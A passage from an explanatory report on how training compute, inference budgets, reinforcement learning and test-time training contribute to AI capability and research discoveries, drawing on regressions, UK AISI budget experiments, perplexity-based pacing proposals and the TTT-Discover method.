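Exams test models on questions that someone else chose and that have known answers, and MMLU-Pro also includes the correct answer among the options. Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis on MATH Level 5, the hardest tier of a set of competition problems. Compute's share at the frontier was similar, at 75% in the first period and 73% in the last. But shared progress was equivalent to an 11-fold increase in compute instead of 7.5-fold, and the efficiency gap between models grew from 41-fold to 186-fold. They suggest that some developers may have targeted mathematics. If so, compute predicts least about an individual model on the exam questions closest to theorem-proving.

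The regression implies how much compute raises the probability p of the rare successes that matter in research. When p is tiny, its log-odds are almost equal to ln p, so the 0.79 added by a tenfold increase in compute multiplies p by e^0.79, or 2.2. Five thousand times the compute would multiply p by nearly 19, turning one in a million into about one in 54,000. Brown and colleagues' curves suggested the same pattern. But it is built into the regression equation, and average scores over a whole exam can't show whether it holds for one very hard problem. If training instead divides a problem's difficulty by a fixed factor, more compute would raise the chance of rare ideas far more than the exam slope implies.

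The sample also ends in March 2025, well before the zeta result and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Mertens and colleagues excluded ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, because they had no data on the compute those models use while answering. When they included these models, compute's share of the variation across all models stayed the same, but frontier progress depended less on training compute. The 6 × N × D rule would miss most of what distinguishes reasoning models from the others.

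Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which models are less likely to max out than a single benchmark. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change to around April 2024 and estimates the acceleration at 90%. Epoch AI describes training compute for the leading models as growing at one steady rate since 2020, about 10,000-fold in total. Steady growth in compute can't easily explain why scores began rising nearly twice as fast. The timing fits reasoning models and reinforcement learning better, although timing alone doesn't show that they caused the change, and a point on the index may not represent the same amount of ability at every level.

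### What else grows with training compute

The regression's period effects control for anything that improved for all developers at once, and its developer effects control for any constant advantage a developer has. The slope can still be biased if a developer's larger models differ from its smaller ones in ways other than compute. Developers often release families of models in several sizes, built with similar data and methods, and comparisons within these families are fairly good evidence that compute itself raises exam scores. Comparing Llama 2 with GPT-4.5 gives weaker evidence, because the models came from different companies 19 months apart, and budgets, staff and data all grew in that time.

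The final training run is also a small part of companies' spending on R&D compute. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) takes total spending from the stock-market filings of two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, and adds an earlier estimate for OpenAI. It converts the training FLOP of each released model into dollars using assumed chip prices and utilisation.

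| Company | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never released. These estimates have wide error bars. MiniMax's share drops to about 12% without its video models, though that is a lower bound because the total still includes research on them. The shares measure spending, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, so final runs probably account for a somewhat larger share of the computation.

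These figures affect how to interpret the regression, because a company that can afford a $500 million final run can also afford billions of dollars' worth of experiments to decide what goes into it. If those experiments improve the model, their benefit may show up in the regression as an effect of the final run's size. Another developer would need the resulting training recipe as well as the same compute to get that benefit, but wouldn't have to pay for the experiments.

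There is reason to doubt that compute is the cause after all, even though experiments use it too. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 innovations used in training Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much compute their inventors needed. About half could have been developed with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, or with a machine containing eight NVIDIA H100 chips, so compute was clearly not the main constraint on those. Among the innovations that did take significant resources, however, the requirements doubled each year. The catalogue also leaves out most of the ideas that failed, because it covers only innovations that developers adopted, and companies may have spent much of their experimental budget on the failures.

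Better data on how companies divide their compute would help settle how much of "algorithmic progress" is really compute spent elsewhere. Companies rarely disclose this, so Denain and Wu had to rely on filings. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish this division as one of three measurements, and includes a snapshot of Anthropic's own.

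### Perplexity as a yardstick

In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed loss as a common measure for comparing developers' models and setting safety standards. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so the two measures rank models identically. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks AI's many techniques mostly harness an intelligence that comes from training a model to predict a very large body of text. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's leaders want developers to agree on limits to how capable AI gets, with safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

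To support the proposal, OpenAI published the loss of its own models on text held back from training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70. This prediction is a reasonable test of whether loss governs research ability, and a stricter one than fitting a curve to old exam scores.

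Loss did not fall steadily between those points. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi (2026) noted that it hardly changed from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and concluded that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from work done after pretraining, the initial phase of learning to predict text. Loss then fell steeply in 2026, the year of the mathematical results. This is consistent with Pachocki's view, but better algorithms and data also lower loss, so the fall alone doesn't show how much was due to compute. The test also used little text, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may come from how OpenAI measured loss.

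Kaplan (2026), lead author of the 2020 scaling-law paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he considers it an inadequate basis for a limit, partly because it does not capture reinforcement learning. He also published Anthropic's own loss curve. According to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Kaplan cautioned that only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable, since each company uses its own data and units.

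The most informative part of the exchange is a comparison of OpenAI models on an index of general capability that Anthropic maintains. The Chinese commentator 极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, gives the figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

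GPT-4.5, at the top of Mertens and colleagues' frontier, gained 10 points over GPT-4o with a much larger pretraining run. The reasoning model o3 gained 22 points with almost no change in loss. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. But o3 also writes far more before it answers, so the 22 points reflect both extra training and extra inference compute. Separating their effects requires experiments that vary one while holding the other fixed.

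This comparison and the regression can both be right, because Mertens and colleagues excluded o1 and similar models. Among the remaining models, more pretraining was the main way to get a higher score.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much models improve in ways that loss doesn't capture. He measured the perplexity of the base models behind 19 open-weight reasoning models from January 2025 to July 2026, then predicted each reasoning model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from the log of that perplexity and the release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about 52% of the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open-weight models (confidence interval 35 to 75%).

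The other 48% can't be attributed entirely to training compute, since better data and methods also lower perplexity. The 52% doesn't come entirely from the developers' own reinforcement learning either. Denain and Wu mention Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train on. An open model that learns from a stronger closed one improves over time even if its own base model doesn't, and some of that improvement comes from the other company's compute.

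A developer can also deliberately make a model's loss a poor measure of its ability. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. It gives real text containing that letter a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite. They think an auditor would easily catch that trick but might miss subtler ones. They are unsure whether further gains from reinforcement learning need better pretraining first, but consider it plausible that today's base models are already good enough to yield a superhuman AI researcher with more reinforcement learning.

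## Longer reasoning: experiments that vary the inference budget

An experimenter can measure what inference compute contributes by taking one trained model and varying only how much computation it may use on each task. Because training is the same at every budget, it can't explain any differences in the results.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has run large experiments of this kind. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models five sets of hard tasks. The models were three successive releases each from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4). They also reanalysed AISI's earlier results on two sets of hacking tasks, which brought the total to 12 models.

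### How the AISI experiment worked

McFadyen and colleagues combined three simple ways of letting a model do more work: larger token budgets, summaries of earlier work, and repeated answers. Each attempt could use 5 to 30 million tokens, or up to 100 million on the hacking tasks. These budgets count what the model reads as well as what it writes. An agent rereads much of its earlier work at each step, so it may write far fewer new tokens than the total.

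When the text of an attempt passed 130,000 tokens, the model summarised the earlier part and continued from the summary. It could also submit up to 999 answers per attempt instead of one. In half the runs on the five main benchmarks, the model received feedback on whether each answer was right, and in the other half only an acknowledgement. A second model ended the attempt if the answers kept repeating. Every model tested made five attempts at each task under each condition.

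The scores at smaller budgets are based on when the first right answer appeared in each attempt. An attempt counted as a success if any of its answers was right, even if the model had no way of knowing which. The score is therefore closer to coverage than to the accuracy a user would see, and it can't fall as the budget grows. When only the first or last answer counted in the runs without feedback, scores dropped on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

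### What larger budgets achieved

The table gives the average gain from raising the budget beyond what evaluators typically allow.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Typical budget, at most (tokens) | Budget tested (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | 86 command-line tasks | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 software problems | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
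| FrontierMath | 12 expert-level mathematics problems | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 expert questions in many fields | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench | 100 difficult medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The software benchmarks barely improved because evaluators already allow large budgets on them. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary from July 2026, starts from a lower budget and reports that increasing it from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance by about 25% on the two software benchmarks. Performance on mathematics and academic questions rose by about 22%, although the budget for Humanity's Last Exam stopped at 5 million. Typical budgets on TerminalBench range from 0.9 to 7.3 million tokens, so most of the improvement on that benchmark falls within the range evaluators already use.

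The FrontierMath gain is the most relevant to research, but it is uncertain. Each of the 12 problems is worth 8.3 points, and the reported spread around the 11.7-point gain was ±11.0. The newer models may also have seen some of the problems in training, because this part of the benchmark is public.

The hacking tasks show the effect over a wider range. About 8% of AISI's short hacking tasks were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. In earlier tests, AISI found that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of points to the success rate. Going from 25 to 50 million tokens would then raise the success rate by about as much as going from 1 to 2 million, but would take 25 times as many additional tokens. No model completed AISI's simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

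A time limit can distort results in the same way as a token limit. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) extended TerminalBench's time limits by up to 32 times. At the standard limits, OpenAI's models scored much higher in Codex, OpenAI's agent program, than in another agent program, Terminus-2. Most of that gap closed with more time, so Codex's advantage was mostly speed.

More tokens may not help a model that keeps repeating the same answer. When McFadyen and colleagues told models whether their FrontierMath answers were right, 65% of attempts succeeded and only 5% used up the token budget. The experimenters stopped the other 30% because the model kept giving essentially the same answer. Some of those attempts might have recovered if they had continued, but they still had tokens left. By contrast, 39% of failed attempts with feedback on TerminalBench ran out of tokens.

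Feedback helped most on Humanity's Last Exam. Letting the model give more answers raised its success rate by 25 percentage points when it was told which ones were wrong, and by 9 points when it wasn't. Feedback made no statistically significant difference on FrontierMath, where models can run programs to check their work, but the sample of 12 problems was too small to rule out an effect.

Another experiment compared one long attempt with ten short ones that shared the same total budget. The ten short attempts raised the success rate on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath, they raised it only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and only when the total budget was close to 10 million tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, splitting the budget helped only above about 23 million tokens. Short attempts have too few tokens to finish tasks that involve a lot of intermediate work, which is consistent with the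 mathematics of serial reasoning.

### Where extra reasoning helps little

All six models stopped improving on HealthBench within the typical budget of 16,000 tokens. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that the models may have lacked the necessary knowledge, that the grading model may have been unable to recognise better answers, or that their set-up may have suited the task poorly. In AISI's interpretation, more computation helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and helps little where feedback is weak or absent.

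However, checking doesn't fully explain the differences. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compares budgets on two security benchmarks by working out what each completed run would have scored with a lower spending limit. Larger budgets raised success on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, but made no meaningful difference on a set of defensive tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 got the best defensive score and cost less to run than some of the models it beat.

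Visual perception is another weak point. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The top five models got 96 to 98% right on a single try. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with these questions than with text, probably because further reasoning can't correct a misread image. Scientists rely on plots, scans and microscope images, so this weakness could limit research systems that would otherwise benefit from longer reasoning.

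A larger inference budget seems to help with some judgements about research. *Proof of Time* (2026) tests how well models judge scientific ideas, using documents frozen before the outcomes were known. Raising the limit on an agent's messages from 15 to 50 greatly improved most models' accuracy. Claude models gained the most, while GPT models levelled off earlier. The documents stayed the same, so the models must have used them better.

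### Why newer models gain more from the same budget

McFadyen and colleagues split the improvement from older to newer models into three parts. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two separate attempts. Reliability is how often the model solves the tasks within its reach, and efficiency is how many output tokens a solution takes. They used a regression to estimate how each part changed from the oldest to the newest models for a task of average difficulty.

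| Benchmark | Change in reach (points) | Change in reliability (points) | Change in tokens per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +63 | +61 | not significant |
| Short hacking tasks | +49 | +22 | −75% |
| TerminalBench | +25 | +15 | −33% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 | +22 | not significant |
| HealthBench | +10 | not significant | −49% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 | +10 | −19% |

The largest gains in reach came mainly from harder tasks. An older model solves everything it can with relatively few tokens, and then its curve flattens. A newer model can also solve more difficult tasks, which often take many tokens, so it continues to improve as the budget grows. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off first, and most of the later ones were still improving at larger budgets.

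Small differences in reliability can also matter a lot on long tasks. Suppose one model gets each step right 99% of the time and another 99.9%, and neither can repair a mistake. Over 100 steps, they succeed 37% and 90% of the time. Over 1,000 steps, the second still succeeds 37% of the time, but the first succeeds only about once in 23,000 attempts, so a budget large enough for 1,000 steps would barely help it. Real agents can repair some mistakes, so this example exaggerates the difference. The AISI experiment also did not test this explanation directly.

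This does fit another of the paper's findings, that newer models gained less from splitting the budget, since a model that rarely gets stuck benefits less from starting again. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one.

The same dependence on the model appears across developers. In *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), agents design the physical layout of analog circuits. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged a score of 0.75 with 11.2 million tokens per task, while the open-weight GLM-5.3 averaged 0.48 with 34.5 million. The models were trained differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the budget, but it does show that a high token count doesn't indicate productive work.

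AISI also expressed the effect of budget as a change in time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the 80% horizon on short hacking tasks from about 2 hours to about 14 hours. For another recent model, the horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

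The better models gained 12 hours and the other one a little over 3, but the proportional gains were similar, about sevenfold and sixfold. The effects of training and inference multiply here, roughly as in the example of the two evaluators, so the number of hours the larger budget adds depends on the model. The proportional gain may also be increasing. Among models released in the previous year, the frontier trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

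But larger budgets can't explain the whole trend. AISI had earlier held the budget at 2.5 million tokens and still found the horizon doubling every 4.7 months from late 2024. Better training and methods must account for that growth, unless later models used more of that budget.

### Trading training compute for inference compute

If training compute and inference compute both improve results, a developer can partly replace one with the other. Yang and colleagues describe early evidence from Snell and colleagues (2024), who compared a small and a large model given equal computation, mainly on mathematics. When it used inference compute well, the small model could match a much larger one on problems that the small model already solved some of the time.

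Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference*, had already estimated exchange rates between training and inference compute for several techniques. Their estimates predate reasoning models and use GPT-4 as the reference point.

| Kind of task | Reduction in training compute | Increase in inference compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks, except those that need specific facts or skills | about 10 times | 10 to 100 times |
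| Tasks with sequential reasoning or separable parts | about 100 times | 100 to 1,000 times |
| Tasks with cheap checking and many parallel attempts | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 100,000 to 1 million times |

Easy checking lets the exchange continue much further before it stops working, but doesn't improve the rate much. The researchers had seen exchanges of that size only in programming and formal mathematics, two of the fields where AI systems have since produced the most research results.

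The rate also depends on how strong the system already is. Villalobos and Atkinson measured this with programs that play the board game Hex by searching through possible moves. For weak programs, about 40 times as much search could replace a tenfold increase in training, while for strong ones, about 13 times as much search could replace a 40-fold increase. Near perfect play, neither could replace the other, because the programs needed a certain minimum of both.

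For a single research problem, extra inference can reduce total compute even if inference has to grow by a larger factor than training shrinks. The zeta run would have taken about 3.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP on a model of Nemotron's size. Suppose a developer could train with a tenth of Nemotron's compute by using 25 times as much inference. Training would then take about 5.9 × 10²⁴ fewer FLOP, which equals the extra inference on more than 70,000 problems of that size. The calculation fails if the weaker model can't solve the problem at all, which is the main uncertainty for research.

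In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) revisited the exchange rate between training and inference compute with data on reasoning models, to find out whether developers could get around a proposed international limit on training compute by using more inference. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to score 70%, while models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300. He estimates that reducing training compute tenfold requires about 25 times as much inference (1.4 orders of magnitude) to compensate.

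His token counts imply a smaller increase in computation. Dividing 1.6 million by 111,300 gives about 14, or 1.2 orders of magnitude. Tokens from a smaller model also take less computation. If the 10²⁴ FLOP models had about a third as many active parameters, computation would increase only about fivefold. The result is still broadly in line with the 2023 estimate, but it's too rough to support a figure as precise as 1.4.

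The pooled data are also weaker evidence than a controlled experiment. Ruiloba Portilla grouped models by training compute and token use, then averaged the ten best scores in each group, so different points on a curve can come from different models. Those models also differ in release date, developer and reinforcement learning. Nobody assigned the token budgets, so models that use more tokens may also be better trained to use long reasoning. Groups with more models are also likely to have higher top-ten averages. An AISI curve, by contrast, shows the same model on the same tasks.

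Ruiloba Portilla's comparison of two OpenAI models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, avoids several of these problems. OpenAI released them on the same day, and the larger one had about nine times the training compute. It also used only 1.4 times as many active parameters per token, so counting tokens is almost the same as counting computation. He compared the models at low, medium and high reasoning effort on several benchmarks.

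The larger model scored higher at every token count. On SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, it gained about five times as much per extra token as the smaller model. On tau2-bench, which tests agents in customer-service conversations, the smaller model gained more. In general, the larger model had the advantage on harder benchmarks. Two models at three settings are too few to establish a general rule, but the pattern suggests that inference replaces training least well on difficult tasks, where research would most need it to.

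Yang and colleagues gave five inexpensive models extra inference and compared their accuracy and cost with those of Claude Opus 5.5 answering once. On competition mathematics, the best of the five, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, rose from 77% to 87% when it wrote three answers and chose among them. This cost $0.18 per problem, while Opus scored 95% for $0.10. On multi-step tasks in simulated apps, Opus scored 93% and DeepSeek never got above 51%. On programming, DeepSeek beat Opus 99% to 93% without any extra inference.

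Prices include developers' profit margins, so these figures don't measure the tradeoff between training and inference compute. They do show that a weaker model can cost more to run and still do worse. But the largest budget in that test was only four times that of a single answer, far below the increases Villalobos and Atkinson considered.

### Does reinforcement learning mainly buy longer outputs?

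Reinforcement learning may improve models mainly by making longer reasoning useful, as Ord (2025) argues from OpenAI's published charts in *How Well Does RL Scale?*. In his example of turning a base model into a reasoning model, reinforcement learning raised the score somewhat at the same length of reasoning. It also let the model productively use reasoning about 30 times as long, which raised the score more.

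He then compared the returns to each kind of compute. On AIME, a mathematics contest for school students, using 100 times the inference compute raised the score of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, from about 20% to about 80%. Using 100 times the reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to about 66%. Each tenfold increase therefore added about 30 points for inference and about 16 for reinforcement learning. At those rates, matching the gain from 100 times the inference compute would take twice as many tenfold increases in reinforcement learning compute, or 10,000 times as much.

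Comparisons between later models gave him some support. He estimates that o3 had about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, and o1 needed about three times as many tokens to match it. Similarly, o3 needed about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5, which fits the same pattern if GPT-5 had another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning.

Ord argues that scaling up reinforcement learning was worthwhile mainly because it began so small. Raising its compute from 1% to 10% of the amount used for pretraining hardly changes the total training compute, but once the two are equal, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. He concluded that developers would soon have to rely on inference, which gives a model more time to solve a problem instead of making it more intelligent. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, he added that steady gains from any kind of compute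 scaling require exponentially growing inputs.

In its reply, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Epoch AI agrees that reinforcement learning opens up new tasks largely by letting models use longer outputs, since those tasks often need more steps. But it considers the 10,000-fold figure unreliable because OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its chart, the chart had few data points, and the slope depends on the training method. In one published comparison at a much smaller scale, a better reinforcement learning algorithm more than doubled the slope, which would eliminate the difference Ord found.

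Epoch AI also argues that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 each year. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to get about 27% of FrontierMath problems right. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the cost in dollars fell by a factor of about three. Some of this trend may reflect small models doing better on benchmarks than on real work.

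Falling costs address Ord's economic worry better than his claim about where ability comes from, because a model can become cheap to run and still need long reasoning for its best results. The FrontierMath figures are harder to reconcile with that claim. The newer model reached the same score with about a ninth of the tokens, so training must sometimes replace long reasoning as well as make it possible.

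The two parts of Ord's split also overlap. A model without reasoning training would probably gain much less from 30 times as many tokens, so part of the benefit of longer reasoning comes from the training. The 100-to-10,000 exchange rate describes models that had already learned to reason at length, so it doesn't show that a developer could skip reinforcement learning and make up for it with more inference.

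### Larger tasks and more compute per task

Growing token use can mean that models need more tokens for the same work, or that they are doing more work. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* reserves the term "inference scaling" for an increase in cost relative to what a person would charge. Suppose a human expert charges $100 an hour and an AI system completes a one-hour task for $5. If it completes a ten-hour task for $50, it still costs 5% as much as the expert. If the longer task costs $800, the system costs 80% as much, and its relative cost can't rise much further before the expert is cheaper.

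Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, suspects that most progress in 2025 came from models completing larger tasks at a similar fraction of what a human would cost. Its graphs use invented data, so they illustrate different kinds of progress but aren't evidence of which kind occurred. Redwood expects a model's costs to grow in proportion to task length up to a point and then much faster, and it expects that point to come at longer tasks for better models.

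AISI has data that bear on this. For 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks, it took the cheapest successful run by any of the models tested and compared its tokens with the time a skilled person would need. The relationship was a power law:

tokens ∝ (human time)^e, with e between about 0.7 and 1.0

A task ten times as long would then take 5 to 10 times as many tokens, so the tokens used per hour of human work would stay the same or fall. AISI also gives rough figures of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for a one-hour task and billions for a one-week task. Those figures rise much more steeply than the fitted exponent implies, so they can't be typical points on the same curve.

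The power law may support Redwood's view less than it appears to, because it pools many models. The longest tasks are likely to be ones that only the newest models can solve. If those models also use fewer tokens, the pooled exponent will be lower than the exponent for any one model.

The horizons at different budgets suggest that the number of tokens needed rises faster than task length at the current frontier. A 20-fold larger budget extended the horizon sevenfold, from 2 to 14 hours, so the allowance per hour of human work rose from about 1.3 million to 3.6 million tokens. These figures are limits, not actual use, and the 80% success requirement raises them. Even so, part of the improvement looks like inference scaling in Redwood's sense.

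METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes the best-known estimates of time horizons, mostly for software tasks and at a 50% success rate. In its earlier results, the doubling time was about four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which retells a report in *MIT Technology Review*. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the estimates in November, adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

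The trend in time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%.

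Neither the trend nor the reanalysis isolates the effect of the inference budget, because successive models differ in training, tools and token use. Results on prepared tasks may also overstate what models achieve in everyday research. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Naam (2026) compared time horizons estimated from METR's trend with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as the horizon for OpenAI's own work and 41 times as long as the horizon for Google's.

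METR also tested models on tasks that depend on judgement. According to Newsroom America, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer, so it has given models much less practice at choosing research directions, whose success may take years to confirm.

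## Search and learning on a single research problem

When a program can score answers, an AI system can use the scores to improve its attempts at a single problem. In the simplest version, the model's weights stay fixed and only its prompt changes. People supply a description of the problem, a starting solution and a scoring program. The system puts one or more earlier solutions and their scores into the prompt, and the model writes a changed version. The scoring program runs and scores the new version, giving it zero if it breaks the rules. The system stores the result and repeats the process, usually favouring high-scoring solutions. Later attempts can then build on earlier ones, as in the example of a theory that takes 30 checkable steps.

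Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) used this kind of loop to look for cap sets. A cap set is a set of points in a grid with three positions along each dimension, chosen so that no three points lie on a line (lines may wrap around the edges). In eight dimensions, the largest known cap set had 496 points, and FunSearch found one with 512. The model wrote versions of a short function that ranked the points, and a fixed program added points in that order, skipping any that would complete a line.

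AlphaEvolve (2025), FunSearch's successor, can rewrite much longer programs. It has been applied to a problem that Paul Erdős posed in 1955. The problem is to split the whole numbers from 1 to 2n into two sets of equal size, A and B, so that the most common difference between a number in A and a number in B occurs as few times as possible. For large n, this minimum is about c × n, but the exact value of the constant c is unknown. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) reports that AlphaEvolve lowered the proven upper bound on c from 0.380927 to 0.380924. The proven lower bound is 0.379005.

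### Training a model on one problem

AlphaEvolve's language model doesn't learn from its attempts. Yuksekgonul and colleagues' method, TTT-Discover, updates the model's weights while it works on the problem, an approach called test-time training. They used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. In each of 50 rounds, the system chose eight starting solutions and the model made 64 attempts to improve each one. After each round, reinforcement learning updated the weights, using the attempts' scores as rewards. A full run of 25,600 attempts cost about $500. They estimate that each attempt took 16,000 tokens, which adds up to about 410 million tokens, 13 times as many as in the zeta run.

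Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average reward, but a discovery needs only one outstanding solution. TTT-Discover therefore maximises

J = ln E[e^(βR)],

where R is an attempt's reward, E is the average over attempts from a given starting solution, and β controls how much the best attempts dominate. Suppose a safe approach always scores 1, while a risky one scores 3 one time in ten and 0 otherwise. The risky approach has a lower average, 0.3. But with β = 2, J is 2 for the safe approach and ln(0.9 + 0.1 × e⁶) ≈ 3.7 for the risky one, so training favours the risky one. Too large a β makes early training unstable, and too small a β gives almost no credit for the tiny improvements that remain later. The method therefore adjusts β for each starting solution.

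To choose starting solutions, the system gives each stored solution s a priority:

Q(s) + w × P(s) × √(1 + T) / (1 + n(s))

Q(s) is the best reward from any attempt that started from s, and P(s) is larger when s itself ranks higher. T is the total number of times the system has built on any solution, n(s) is the number of times it has built on s or its descendants, and w is a constant. The second term favours solutions that the system has rarely tried to improve, which stops it from using its whole budget on a solution that did well early.

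The table compares the results with 25,600 independent attempts by the same model, from which the scoring program picked the best.

| Problem | Best human | Best earlier AI | Best of 25,600 independent attempts | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős upper bound (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| GPU kernel on an A100 chip, microseconds (lower is better) | 4,531 | none | 9,220 | 2,198 |
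| Same kernel task on an H100 chip | 1,371 | none | 5,390 | 1,161 |
| Geometry programming contest (higher is better) | 566,997 | 558,026 | 554,171 | 567,062 |
| Scheduling programming contest (higher is better) | 847,674,723 | 848,373,282 | 772,429,752 | 848,414,228 |
| Denoising single-cell data from blood (higher is better) | 0.64 | none | 0.62 | 0.71 |

The GPU kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics chip, performs an operation used in protein-structure prediction. The denoising task is to correct errors in measurements of which genes individual cells are using.

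The improvements vary greatly in size. The A100 kernel was about twice as fast as the best human entry, although kernels were timed only on the H100 during training. In the geometry contest, the AI program beat the best human by 0.01%, and the search started from an earlier AI program that would have placed fifth. On the Erdős problem, AlphaEvolve had improved on the human record, and the new bound improved on AlphaEvolve's by 16 times as much. Together, the two AI improvements closed less than 3% of the gap between the upper and lower bounds.

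Yuksekgonul and colleagues report results for every problem they tried, including the failures. TTT-Discover only matched the best known results for packing circles into a square. It fell short of AlphaEvolve on one of two related inequalities and did not significantly beat the best human entry in a second kernel competition.

The successful solutions mostly refine known techniques. The organisers of the first kernel competition found that the winning kernel used a strategy similar to the best human ones but carried it out better. On the inequality where TTT-Discover set a record, the model used linear programming, as an earlier paper had, and then concentrated on the constraints closest to binding. This was useful mathematics, but it didn't require a new concept of the kind Newton introduced.

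### How much learning adds to search

Yuksekgonul and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time on the H100 kernel task. These are the best running times in microseconds, with the same number of attempts in every case.

| Training during the search | Every attempt starts from scratch | Attempts build on earlier solutions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,352 | 2,061 |
| To raise the average reward | 5,329 | 1,986 |
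| To favour the best solutions | 5,274 | 1,203 |

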